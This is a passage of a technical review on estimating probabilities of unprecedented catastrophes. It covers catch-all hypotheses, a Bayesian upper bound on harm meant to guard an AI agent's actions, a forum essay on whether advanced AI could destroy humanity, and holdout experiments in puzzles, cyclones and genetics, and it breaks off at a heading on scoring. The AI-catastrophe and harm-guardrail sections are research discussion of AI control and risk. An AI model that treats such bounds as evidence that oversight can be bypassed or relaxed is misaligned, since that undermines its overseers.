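Statisticians argued about the catch-all hypothesis, "something else", in a discussion published in 1962, which Deborah Mayo reproduces in *G.A. Barnard* (2014). Leonard Savage thought it would work well enough as long as people could honestly consider it improbable. George Barnard objected that nobody knows how likely a penny is to come up heads if "something else" is true. Statisticians need that figure to update the catch-all's probability with Bayes's rule. Dennis Lindley replied that statisticians could state their results assuming that the truth is on their list of hypotheses, and add new hypotheses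 as people thought of them.

Lindley's answer works for comparing known explanations, but it is not enough for forecasting catastrophes, because much of the danger may come from causes that nobody has listed. To get a reserve from the catch-all, the estimator has to multiply the probability that the catch-all is true by the probability of catastrophe if it is. Suppose the catch-all has a probability of 1 per cent. If catastrophe would then follow one storm in ten, the reserve is 0.001. If it would follow one storm in 100,000, the reserve is 0.0000001. The data support neither the 1 per cent nor either of these catastrophe rates.

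*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a model that combines different views of consciousness to assess whether particular systems are conscious. Its developers considered adding an "Unknown Theory X" as a catch-all but left it out because they did not know how probable such a theory was or what it would predict. They also thought the model's more general views already covered many theories nobody has yet proposed.

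Leaving out improbable hypotheses can still cause large errors. In *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, Fitelson and Thomason (2008) set out an assumption that would make leaving them out safe, namely that anyone who can approximate the total probability of a theory's rivals can also approximate how well those rivals predict the evidence. The food inspector's case shows how this assumption can fail. Suppose she initially gives contaminated strips a probability of 1 in 1,000 and divides the rest equally between a careful and a careless kitchen. Ignoring the strips would barely change her other starting probabilities. But contaminated strips make five positive tests certain, so after those tests their probability is about 86 per cent.

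In version two, no such evidence can arrive before the catastrophe. The catch-all keeps its original probability no matter how long the training records are, so nobody can tell from them whether that probability was set wrongly.

Wenmackers and Romeijn assign the catch-all a set of possible probabilities instead of a single figure. When someone proposes a new theory, they split the old catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, and keep the ratios between the older theories' probabilities the same. This is a sensible way to revise a list of theories, but it does not give a forecaster a single probability for a danger that is still missing from the list.

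*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) offers a more ambitious solution, in which the list contains every reasonable hypothesis from the start. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler hypotheses start with higher probability.

But the length of a program depends on the programming language. If describing the dangerous world takes 10 more bits than describing the safe one, the dangerous world starts out 1,024 times less probable. In another language the difference might be only 3 bits, which would make the dangerous world 8 times less probable. Evidence usually makes such choices matter less, but in version two it never favours either world, so the choice of language alone would change the estimator's answer by a factor of more than 100.

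### A safety bound that must include the true theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a safe upper limit instead of a single best estimate. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, they imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, one of whom has the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that person's warning. If the committee instead adopted the highest probability of harm that any member gave, it could never underestimate the danger. But it would also have to obey its most far-fetched member, so Bengio and colleagues keep only the more plausible theories:

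1. Rank the theories by their probability given the data.
2. Keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Take the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives.

The user chooses an acceptable chance of failure, *δ*. If *α* is smaller than *δ* times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the result never falls below the true probability of harm, however much data arrives. This holds because the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below *δ* times its prior is at most *δ*.

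In version two of the storm test, suppose the dangerous world has a prior probability of 0.01 and the safe world 0.99. For a 5 per cent chance of failure, *α* has to be below 0.0005. The training data never change the two probabilities, so the method keeps the dangerous world and gives an upper limit of 0.0005, which is the true value. If *α* were 0.05, the method would drop the dangerous world and give an upper limit of zero.

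The bound can therefore protect against a step that nobody has seen, provided that someone has thought of it. If the true theory has a prior of zero, no positive *α* meets the condition, and evidence cannot raise the theory's probability above zero because Bayes's rule multiplies the prior. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and a reasoner who considers only two possibilities, a bias towards heads and an equal bias towards tails. The reasoner's belief swings between the two forever. Adding a catch-all theory does not solve the problem, because the method needs a probability of harm from every theory it keeps.

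The paper also gives a simpler bound for independent data from a single source. It requires each theory to predict different data, so that the true theory eventually becomes the most probable. The safe and dangerous worlds fail this requirement because they predict the same training data. Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar pair, in which one theory predicts harm and the other predicts recorded harm. The evidence cannot distinguish the two theories as long as the recording works.

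Even when the bound holds, it may be too cautious to use. Bengio and colleagues tested it in a simulated game with ten actions, in which a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. With a very small *α*, the method prevented most explosions by forbidding almost every action. With *α* close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were common. The researchers gave each of the 1,024 possible reward rules the same prior, so the experiment did not test what happens when the true rule is not among the candidates.

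The storm test shows why excessive caution is hard to avoid with unseen steps. Suppose someone adds a theory that every storm poisons the water in towns with full tanks beside a reservoir, and gives it a prior of 0.01. No training town has that layout, so the data provide no evidence against the theory. The upper limit rises from 0.0005 to 1, and the method would forbid any action that depended on surviving a storm. The method's result depends heavily on which dangers people list and the prior probability they give each one.

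### When experts dispute the mechanism

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to real disputes, particularly over whether advanced AI will destroy humanity. It calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks would reach roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The essay argues that an asteroid impact has such a probability but a catastrophe with a disputed mechanism does not.

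Another year without disaster may fit an optimistic theory and a pessimistic one equally well. If both predict everything observed so far, the evidence leaves their odds unchanged. The essayist argues that averaging over many theories may not help, because each framework has its own language, and changing the language can make a whole group of pessimistic theories look simple or complicated. The length of the program needed to translate one language into the other limits how much they can disagree, but this limit may be large.

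New evidence could even increase disagreement between the frameworks. If an AI model found many unknown security flaws, this would be a sign under one framework that AI is getting out of control, and under another a warning that will prompt governments to act in time. The essayist argues that such conflicts could delay agreement until long after policymakers need it.

A commenter objected with the example of a planet that no meteor has ever hit. Its inhabitants see a moon-sized object heading for them, and they know enough physics to work out that the impact would probably kill them. The commenter thought evidence about algorithms, economics and politics could similarly settle the question of AI, at least for an ideal reasoner who could simulate a million civilisations.

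The essayist accepted the meteor example but replied that the mechanism is familiar even though the event is unprecedented. The inhabitants have watched other objects move under gravity, and new observations would show which predictions of the path were right. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism itself. Unlimited computing power would not supply the missing evidence, because the reasoner would still have to choose among the possible worlds that fit the data.

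The meteor is a good example of a compositional problem, since the inhabitants can combine known facts about motion and collisions. It shows that people can sometimes calculate the probability of an event without precedent, which the essay never denied. The reply about computing power is also correct for version two of the storm test, because an estimator could simulate both the safe and dangerous worlds perfectly and still fail to identify which one it was in.

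The dispute over AI is less clearly like version two. The essay assumes, without showing, that the rival theories make the same predictions until the catastrophe. If each month's evidence were 5 per cent more probable under one theory than under the other, the odds would change by a factor of about 19 in five years. Conflicting interpretations could slow this change, but the essay does not measure how common they are. A disputed mechanism might also consist of familiar steps that nobody has yet combined correctly.

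The essayist goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would not settle the matter. If a theory puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent every year, the probability of a thousand safe years is about 1 in 23,000, so such a record would be strong evidence against that theory. The claim holds only for theories that predict no danger until something changes, such as AI reaching an ability that no system yet has.

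The essay also argues that if the catastrophe means a permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite period of observation can confirm it, because humanity might still recover later. This is a problem for some definitions of existential risk, but a simulation can detect when water is poisoned.

When rival theories predict the same evidence, their probabilities still depend on the priors. The essayist proposes finding an event that must come before the catastrophe under every rival theory, and settling in advance how its occurrence would change the estimates. For a new pandemic, that event could be sustained transmission between people. In the storm test, a designer could add pressure readings from a full tank that has lost its cooling. Version two would then have indirect traces, and the designer could check whether the estimator raises its answer when the pressure climbs and lowers it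 when the pressure stays flat.

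## Experiments that compared new combinations with new elements

Researchers have rarely tested new combinations and new elements in the same system. Doing so makes the comparison fairer, because the subject and scoring can stay the same while only the held-out material changes. The most useful examples come from logic puzzles, weather forecasting and genetics. None of them involves estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and most of their new elements resemble something in the training data.

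### Logic puzzles with hidden rules

The Sudoku-like puzzles of Gangloff and Hůla allow the closest comparison. Each puzzle is a six-by-six grid with some blank cells. Every row and column must contain the numbers 1 to 6, and each puzzle adds two to four extra rules from the pool of 49. One extra rule forbids equal numbers a chess knight's move apart. Others, called link rules, make each number in one row equal the corresponding number in another row plus a fixed amount, wrapping from 6 back to 1.

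Gangloff and Hůla trained small neural networks, with about a million parameters each, on 500 combinations of rules. Some networks had to infer the rules from the filled cells alone. Others received a symbolic description of each rule, giving its type, whether it applied to rows or columns, its position and any number it used. A third group received two solved grids that obeyed the same rules as the puzzle. An answer counted as correct only if all 36 cells were right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

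| What was new in the test | No information | Symbolic description | Two solved grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The full set of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| A pairing of rules | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule whose parts had met in training | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule whose parts had never met | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

A new set of rules is the milder kind of compositional holdout. To test new pairings, Gangloff and Hůla split the pool into two groups and removed every training combination that mixed the two. This strict holdout also violates the connected-support condition.

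The rows come from different training sets and test puzzles, so it is safer to compare each figure with the no-information result in its own row. By that comparison, the description added 33 percentage points when the full set of rules was new, but only 4.5 when a pairing was new. When the parts of a rule had never appeared together in training, the network with the description scored 17.5 points below the no-information network. In six further sets of training and test worlds, networks with descriptions also scored below the no-information networks, by 9 to 17 points.

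The rules in the last two rows are links between columns. Gangloff and Hůla removed five such links from training. In the easier case, training still included the other ten column links. In the harder case, it included links between rows but none between columns.

Even the harder case reuses familiar components, since the network had met links, columns, positions and amounts in other rules. It is an unseen-step holdout if each whole rule counts as a step, but a compositional one if each component does. The designer's check supports the first reading, because someone could have made links work differently for columns without changing any training puzzle. Still, the row links provide a strong analogy, while the training towns in version two of the storm test provide much weaker evidence about tanks.

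New rules were not always harder than new pairings. When training included other column links, the description added 22 points on the hidden links, compared with 4.5 points on the new pairings. Labeling a test "new rule" or "new pairing" is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty unless the designer also reports which similar steps the estimator was trained on.

The results with solved grids come from a different kind of test, because both grids obey the hidden rule and so give the network evidence about it before it answers. The equivalent in the storm example would be giving the estimator records from two towns where full tanks had lost their cooling. The 65 per cent score shows that the network can learn from new examples, but not how well it would do without them.

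### How much exposure a new rule needs

Gangloff and Hůla then varied how many training combinations included one of the ten other column links, while keeping the five hidden links and the test puzzles the same.

| Training combinations with another column link | No information | Symbolic description | Two solved grids | Description, new set of familiar rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 | 98.3 |
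| 5 | 52.5 | 48.5 | 70.0 | 98.5 |
| 25 | 53.2 | 48.0 | 77.0 | 98.4 |
| 100 | 57.7 | 79.0 | 86.6 | 98.2 |
| 228 | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 | 97.8 |

With 25 combinations, each of the other ten links already appeared at least once, but the description did not help until the next level, with 100 combinations. This supports the earlier point that it is not enough for a causal step to appear once in an inventory.

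Accuracy on new sets of familiar rules stayed near 98 per cent throughout, while accuracy on the hidden links more than doubled. A test designer who ran only the compositional test would have found no difference between these networks.

A similar experiment added training combinations that mixed the two groups of rules. With 25 mixed combinations out of 500, accuracy on the test pairings rose from 67.6 to 89.2 per cent for networks with descriptions. About a third of those pairings had now appeared in training, so the test was no longer strict, but they probably do not explain the whole gain. If accuracy had reached 98.5 per cent on that third and stayed at 67.6 on the rest, the average would have been about 78 per cent. The networks apparently learned something about combining rules across the two groups that helped with unseen pairings too.

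Gangloff and Hůla suggest that a correct description does harm because a network that always receives one never learns to work out the rules from the grid, so it has no other way to find them when the description contains an unfamiliar combination. To test this, they blanked out the description for a random half of the training examples, a method they call description dropout. Accuracy on the hidden links, with no other column links in training, rose from 34.6 to 58.8 per cent, above the 52.1 per cent of the no-information network. Accuracy on new sets of familiar rules fell only slightly, from 98.3 to 96.5 per cent.

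Gangloff and Hůla also hid the description during the test. The ordinary network solved 28 per cent of the puzzles with hidden links, while the network trained with dropout solved 52.4 per cent. The latter result was about the same as that of a network that had never received descriptions. This fits the explanation that the ordinary network used the descriptions as a crutch, although Gangloff and Hůla did not examine what happens inside the networks.

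An earlier version of the study had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about compositional tests, with only 66 per cent accuracy on new sets of familiar rules. To find out why, the researchers ran both the old and new training code on the old and new divisions of the data. With either code, accuracy was about 66 per cent on the old division and 95 per cent or more on the new one. The apparent inability to combine rules came from one particular choice of training and test worlds. A designer of catastrophe tests should therefore repeat a result with several divisions before drawing conclusions about the estimator.

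All these networks had the same basic design. Gangloff and Hůla did not test large language models or systems that reason in words, so the percentages may not apply to such models or systems.

### Cyclones removed from the weather record

*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (Kang et al., 2024) made a similar comparison between new combinations and values outside the training range, using video-generating models trained on simulated objects that moved and collided. Larger models with more data got better at new combinations of familiar elements, but they still failed when the objects' motion fell outside the range seen in training. The models tended to copy the closest training example instead of applying a general law. Because it tested 2024 systems, the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

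Sun and colleagues used real weather in their cyclone experiment and included a control that any catastrophe test could copy. They measured cyclone strength by air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. To remove Category 3 to 5 cyclones, they deleted every training sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which was a quarter of the data.

A model trained on the remaining data might do badly simply because it had less to learn from. Sun and colleagues therefore made another training set of the same size by removing samples at random, while keeping every sample with a strong cyclone and the same balance of seasons. They also made one set that lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific and another that lacked them only in the North Atlantic. They trained five copies of FourCastNet, from different random starting points, on each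 of these four sets and on the full record, for a total of 25 models.

The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. One of them, Hurricane Lee in 2023, had winds that rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Models trained on the full record and models trained without a random quarter of it both forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and nearly all their forecasts reached Category 5. Models trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then strengthen very slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hectopascals for all five days.

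The random removal shows that the amount of data was not the problem. The comparison is imperfect because keeping every strong cyclone raised their share of the samples from a quarter to a third. But models trained on the full record, where that share was a quarter, did about as well, so the missing cyclones remain the best explanation.

For the storm test, the equivalent control would be an estimator that keeps town C but drops the same number of runs at random from the other towns. If that estimator does well and the one without town C does badly, the designer can attribute the failure to the missing step.

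The failed cyclone forecasts were false negatives. They predicted a moderate Category 3 storm when a devastating one was coming, and they contained no sign of a problem. For each storm, Sun and colleagues ran each model's five copies from 51 slightly different starting conditions, which gave 255 forecasts. When the models were trained without strong cyclones, no forecast reached the lowest pressure observed. A few fell as low as 970 hectopascals, the Category 5 threshold, but only because the simulation had become unstable. Anyone who took the share of forecasts predicting an outcome as its probability would have given the real outcome a probability of zero.

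The models' forecasts even weakened storms that were already strong at the start, as if pulling them back towards values typical of their training data. Yet these models did as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so ordinary tests did not reveal the failure, as in the puzzle experiment.

### Why some strong storms helped and others did not

Removing strong cyclones from a single ocean basin created a test much closer to a compositional holdout. The models had seen strong cyclones elsewhere and ordinary weather in that basin, but never the two together. These models did much better than the ones that had seen no strong cyclones anywhere, forecasting that every tested storm would strengthen, and many of their forecasts passed the Category 5 threshold.

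The transfer was only partial. In the western Pacific, the models trained without local strong cyclones matched those trained on the full record on 3 of 13 storms. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may have had too few strong cyclones to learn from, since about half of the samples removed from the worldwide set came from western Pacific storms. The random-removal control cannot rule this out, because it kept all the strong cyclones. A better control would remove the same number of strong cyclones at random from all basins.

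The models that failed had been trained on very low pressures. Ordinary winter storms outside the tropics often have pressures as low as those in a Category 5 cyclone, and all of these storms remained in the training data. They did not help because they work differently from tropical cyclones. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from heat released as water vapour condenses, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, and their winds have a different pattern and are much less closely related to the central pressure.

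A range check on pressure alone would therefore have classed the missing cyclones as familiar. The training data had to include examples of the right relationship between pressure, wind and heat, not just low pressure. The worldwide removal is best described as a test of an out-of-range step, where the range is that of tropical cyclones rather than storms in general.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed basic physics. In real cyclones, above the lowest layer of air, the force from the pressure difference between the centre and the edge balances the forces from the wind's rotation and the Earth's. Forecasts from both the models trained on the full record and those trained without strong cyclones broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre. Because both groups had this flaw, it can't explain why only one failed, so forcing a model to maintain the balance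 might not help it forecast stronger storms.

### Newer weather models

FourCastNet gives one forecast from each starting point, while several newer models produce a range of possible outcomes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these newer models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones and compared them with IFS-ENS, a leading physics-based system that also gives many forecasts for each storm.

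Chalumeau and colleagues scored the paths by turning each model's forecasts into a map of likely positions and checking how much probability the map placed near the storm's actual position. FGN did better than the physics-based system on about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that the team could score. GenCast did better than the physics-based system on 68 per cent of its test storms from 2021 to 2023, and FourCastNet 3 did better on 58 per cent.

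Both FGN and the version of GenCast tested on the 2025 storms tended to forecast peak winds that were too weak, and the spread of their forecasts did not properly match the outcomes. The weak winds may partly come from the training data, because all three models learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. FGN and that version of GenCast received further training on more detailed data, but their wind strengths stayed close to those in ERA5.

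These results show that AI models can forecast real cyclones well when the record contains similar ones. They do not overturn the finding of Sun and colleagues, because Chalumeau and colleagues used existing models and did not remove any storms from training. It is still unknown whether the newer models could extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones, and testing this would require retraining them without the strong ones.

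### Pairs of familiar genes

Geneticists have compared the two kinds of novelty more often than anyone else. In a typical experiment, they make one gene in a cell more or less active and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They can also alter two genes at once. Predicting the effect of a new pair resembles a compositional holdout if the training data include each gene altered alone. Predicting the effect of a gene never altered in the training data resembles an unseen-step holdout, in which the unseen step is usually a new instance of a familiar type.

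Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested predictions for both new combinations and new elements. For combinations, they used an experiment in which Norman and colleagues had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. They trained seven deep-learning models on all the single genes and half the pairs, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs.

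They compared the models with a simple rule that adds the two genes' separate effects on a logarithmic scale. If one gene raises a third gene's activity by 1 unit on this scale and the other raises it by 0.5, the rule predicts a rise of 1.5. A smaller rise would mean that the two genes partly cancel each other's effects, and a larger rise would mean that they reinforce each other. The rule ignores such interactions and does not use the training pairs.

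Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than this rule. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found clear interactions between genes in 5,035 of 124,000 measurements, about 4 per cent, but no model was better at locating them than a rule that always predicts no change from an untreated cell. For most genes, three of the models gave nearly the same prediction whichever genes the researchers had activated.

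Interacting genes pose the same problem as the flooded pumps in the storm test, so the pair test is purely compositional only where the genes' effects are additive. When genes interact, the test may contain an unseen step.

A model might still learn how interactions tend to work from other pairs in the training data. Gao (2026), in *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?*, found that four basic patterns accounted for half of the variation in the interactions in the Norman data. But none of the specialised neural networks that Gao tested consistently used such patterns to beat addition. The table gives some of the results, as average error over all measured genes, for Norman's data and for a second experiment by Joung, Zhang and colleagues.

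| Method | Error, Norman | Beat addition, Norman | Error, Joung–Zhang | Beat addition, Joung–Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the two effects | 0.0142 | – | 0.0190 | – |
| Ridge regression, a simple linear method | 0.0118 | 60 of 75 | 0.0187 | 18 of 44 |
| CPA, a neural network | 0.0175 | 11 of 75 | 0.0192 | 29 of 44 |
| GEARS, a neural network that uses gene relationships | 0.0336 | 0 of 75 | 0.0512 | 0 of 44 |

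Gao also tested whether common measures of novelty could identify bad predictions. The Mahalanobis distance, one of the checks in *AnyGoal*, was no better than chance at identifying GEARS's worst predictions. This is expected in a compositional test, because both genes are familiar and only their combination is new. Passing such a check helps to show that a test is compositional, but it is little evidence that the model's prediction is reliable.

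The distance between the model's prediction and simple addition was a much better warning sign. On the Norman data, it almost perfectly identified the predictions with the largest errors, partly because a prediction far from addition must be wrong if addition is nearly right. It was much weaker when Gao counted only the 20 genes that changed most. An estimator of catastrophe probabilities could similarly compare its answer with the product of the separate steps' probabilities, but this check would be misleading in a world where the storm also floods the pumps.

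In *OCCAM*, Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026) describe the most recent model to beat addition, a network trained on the effects of 105 single genes and never on pairs. To predict a pair, the network applies the effect of one gene and then uses the result as the starting point for the other. It repeats this in the opposite order and averages the two answers. The researchers used 20 pairs to decide when to stop training and tested the network on 111 others. Its predictions matched the measured changes more closely than addition did.

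This improvement comes from a single dataset, but it held whether or not the effects of a pair nearly add up. Chaining two predictions also resembles the calculation in version one of the storm test, where the result of one step becomes the input to the next. Bendidi and colleagues built the chaining into the method, so the network did not have to learn that steps can be chained.

### Genes that nobody altered in training

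Unseen genes have no measured effect to add, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used two other simple rules. One always predicts the average result across the altered genes in training. The other is a linear model that places genes with similar behaviour close together. On three datasets, no deep-learning model consistently beat either.

A linear model that described each gene by its measured effects in a different type of cell consistently did better than every other method. It predicted better because the test was easier, since researchers had already altered the "unseen" gene in that other cell type. In the storm example, this is like finding records of the missing tanks in another country. The test had become largely compositional because it combined a known gene alteration with a new cell type.

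Knowing what genes do can help without such measurements. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on six datasets in which every test gene was absent from training. The best overall was a random forest (a standard method that averages many decision trees) that used a public catalogue of gene functions. The catalogue lets a model guess a new gene's effect from genes with similar functions, and so plays the same role as the boiling point of an unfamiliar chemical.

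Two other studies sorted their test gene pairs by whether training had included neither gene, one gene or both: *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) and *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026). In both studies, predictions were generally better when training had included more of the pair's genes. Li and colleagues also found that addition and linear models often beat more complex ones when training had included at least one of the genes.

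This is the clearest evidence from genetics that new elements are harder than new combinations, but a pair of unseen genes involves both difficulties. The model must estimate each gene's effect and any interaction between them, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the error comes from the individual effects and how much from the interaction.

Bendidi and colleagues compared new combinations of gene and cell type with entirely new cell types. They first tested a model on 611 genes in liver-derived cells. Its training data included those genes in other cells, and other genes in the liver-derived cells. On average, the predicted changes agreed with one half of the real measurements better than the other half did, which is possible because the measurements are noisy. When the cell type itself was absent from training, the model still distinguished the effects of different genes better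 than competing models did, but it remained poor at predicting the actual levels of activity.

### A dispute over how to score the gene models

Simple rules may seem accurate partly because of how they are scored. Viñas Torné and colleagues showed that altered cells often share a general response, such as a reaction to stress, whichever gene the researchers changed. In one dataset, 46 per cent of altered cells were in the phase of growth before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25 per cent of untreated cells. A model that predicts only this shared response can score well without using any information about the particular gene. On all ten of their datasets, predicting the average response of altered cells scored better than three well-known models on one common measure.

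Weak effects cause a similar problem, because when altering a gene changes very little, a model can get almost every measurement right by predicting the measurements of an untreated cell. Li and colleagues found correlations above 0.95 between predicted and measured activity on most of their datasets, although most models were bad at identifying which genes' activity had changed. A catastrophe estimator could likewise look accurate by always predicting the average disaster rate, or zero.

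Supporters of deep learning argue that poor measures have hidden real progress. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller, Mejia and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 measures on 14 datasets to see whether each could separate good predictions from uninformative ones. On the measures that passed, deep-learning models beat the average and linear rules for single genes, and sometimes beat addition for pairs.

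Measures that identify the most affected genes also have faults. Panagopoulos and colleagues found that scoring software often copies a model's single prediction many times to match the number of real cells, and a statistical test then treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, this multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6, so tiny predicted effects can look significant. By one measure, the winning method changed in 87 per cent of comparisons when the list of genes grew from 50 to its maximum length.

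*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, concludes that it is still unclear whether large pretrained models beat the simple rules. Ahlmann-Eltze, Viñas Torné, Li, Gao, Bendidi and their colleagues all used the Norman data, so the results on pairs depend heavily on one experiment. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across five separate experiments would be.

### What the comparisons have in common

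The table shows the design that each of the main tests most resembles.

| Study | What the test hid | Closest design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangloff and Hůla | Full sets of rules | Mild compositional holdout | Nearly perfect with a description |
| Gangloff and Hůla | Pairings between two groups of rules | Strict compositional holdout | Description added little |
| Gangloff and Hůla | Rules whose parts had never met | Unseen-step holdout with familiar parts | Description did harm |
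| Sun and colleagues | Strong cyclones in one basin | Compositional holdout | Partial success |
| Sun and colleagues | Strong cyclones everywhere | Out-of-range step | Forecasts far too weak |
| Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | Pairs of familiar genes | Compositional holdout, except where genes interact | Worse than addition |
| Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | Single genes | New instance of a familiar type | No consistent gain over simple rules |
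| Bendidi and colleagues | Familiar genes in a familiar cell type | Compositional holdout | Close agreement on the pattern of change |

In all three fields, models did better when training included something that worked the same way as the hidden material. Other column links helped with the hidden links, cyclones from another ocean helped with local ones, and measurements from another cell type helped with unseen genes. Superficial similarity, such as the very low pressures in winter storms, was not enough.

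The results conflict most on how easily models combine familiar elements. The puzzle networks were almost perfect on new sets of rules, while most gene models predicted less accurately than adding the effects of the individual genes. This is probably because a puzzle rule means the same thing whatever other rules apply, whereas one gene can change the effect of another. Gene measurements are also noisy, and a puzzle has one exact solution. A synthetic world with independent steps will therefore resemble the puzzles more than the cells, and success there may be weak evidence of how well a model handles disasters in which the steps interact.

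Most of these experiments measured accuracy rather than probability. The puzzle networks had to fill in a grid correctly, the gene models had to predict average activity, and the cyclone models of Sun and colleagues had to forecast pressure. Chalumeau and colleagues scored probabilities for a storm's position, but only for storms that occurred. They left out cases in which no cyclone formed, which are also needed to judge whether a model gives the right chance of one. A catastrophe test needs both kinds of case, because an estimator can also fail by giving a high probability to disasters that almost never happen.

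## Scoring the estimates

In a compositional holdout, the tester can compare the estimator's answer directly with the true probability of the chain. A score that works there can mislead in an unseen-step holdout, where the right answer depends on how the worlds are generated. The tester therefore has to judge the estimator over many worlds from the same generator.

### Measuring error when the answer is known

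The true probability in version one of the storm test is 0.0005. Suppose one estimator outputs zero and another outputs 0.0015. The Brier score, a common measure for yes-or-no forecasts, depends on the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, which is 0.00000025 for the first estimator and 0.000001 for the second. The first estimator therefore gets the better score, even though it rules out the catastrophe.

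Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that, for any event with a probability below one-half, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above every forecast more than twice the true probability. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that people judge errors in small probabilities by ratios instead of differences.

A tester can do the same by using a logarithmic scale:

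log error = log₁₀(estimate ÷ truth)

An answer ten times too high has a log error of 1, and one ten times too low has a log error of −1. The answer of 0.0015 has a log error of 0.48. The tester can average the absolute errors over several chains, so that high and low answers do not cancel out. An answer of zero has no finite log error, so the tester should count zeros separately.

This scale treats a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate as equally bad, which may not suit a safety test. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses a loss of *r* − ln *r* − 1, where *r* is the truth divided by the estimate. A tenfold underestimate then gives a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate.

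The choice of penalty can change which method scores best. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared ways of estimating how often small language models produce a particular rare token (a word or part of a word). One method, which tended to overestimate, came first when underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates. When the penalties were nearly symmetric, Parulekar and Liu's own, less biased method beat it on two of three models and tied on the third. The tester should therefore choose the penalty before seeing any answers.

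### A family of worlds with a hidden route

For example, a generator might give every world the known chain, which causes the catastrophe with a probability of 0.0005 per storm. One world in ten also has a hidden route, with no trace in the training data, that causes the same catastrophe with a probability of 0.02. In those worlds, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − 0.9995 × 0.98 = 0.0205. The average over all worlds is 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.0205 = 0.0025.

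The estimator cannot distinguish the worlds, so its best estimate is 0.0025 in all of them. This is five times too high in an ordinary world and about eight times too low in a world with the hidden route. An estimator that always returns 0.0005 is exactly right in nine worlds out of ten, but it is five times too low on average and about 41 times too low where the hidden route exists.

Here, the answer with the smallest average squared log error is 0.0005 × 41^0.1, or about 0.0007, which is less than a third of the right answer. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe, so squared log error is not proper. This does no harm in a compositional holdout, where the data allow only one answer.

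The logarithmic score, or log score, is a proper score equal to the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If *f* is the forecast probability of a catastrophe, the score is ln *f* when one occurs and ln(1 − *f*) otherwise. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

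Suppose the tester simulates one storm in each of 10,000 worlds. About 25 catastrophes will occur, compared with the five that an estimator answering 0.0005 would expect. An estimator that answers 0.0025 scores better by about 20 points:

- It gains ln(0.0025 ÷ 0.0005) = 1.61 points for each catastrophe, or about 40 points for 25 catastrophes.
- It loses ln(0.9995 ÷ 0.9975) = 0.002 points for each world without a catastrophe, or about 20 points for 9,975 worlds.

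*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, if the events are independent, the total log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole set of outcomes. A difference of 20 points means that the outcomes were roughly 600 million times as probable under the better forecasts.

With fewer worlds, luck matters more. In 1,000 worlds the tester would expect only 2.5 catastrophes. About 29 per cent of the time there would be fewer than two, and the worse estimator would then win. With 10,000 worlds this would happen about 0.3 per cent of the time. Detecting smaller differences between forecasts takes more data. Serafini and colleagues considered 10,000 independent events with a probability of 0.001 each, and compared the correct forecast with one three times too low. When they used confidence intervals to compare log scores,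 the correct forecast was clearly better only 30 per cent of the time, and usually neither forecast was clearly better.

### Using the true probabilities instead of outcomes

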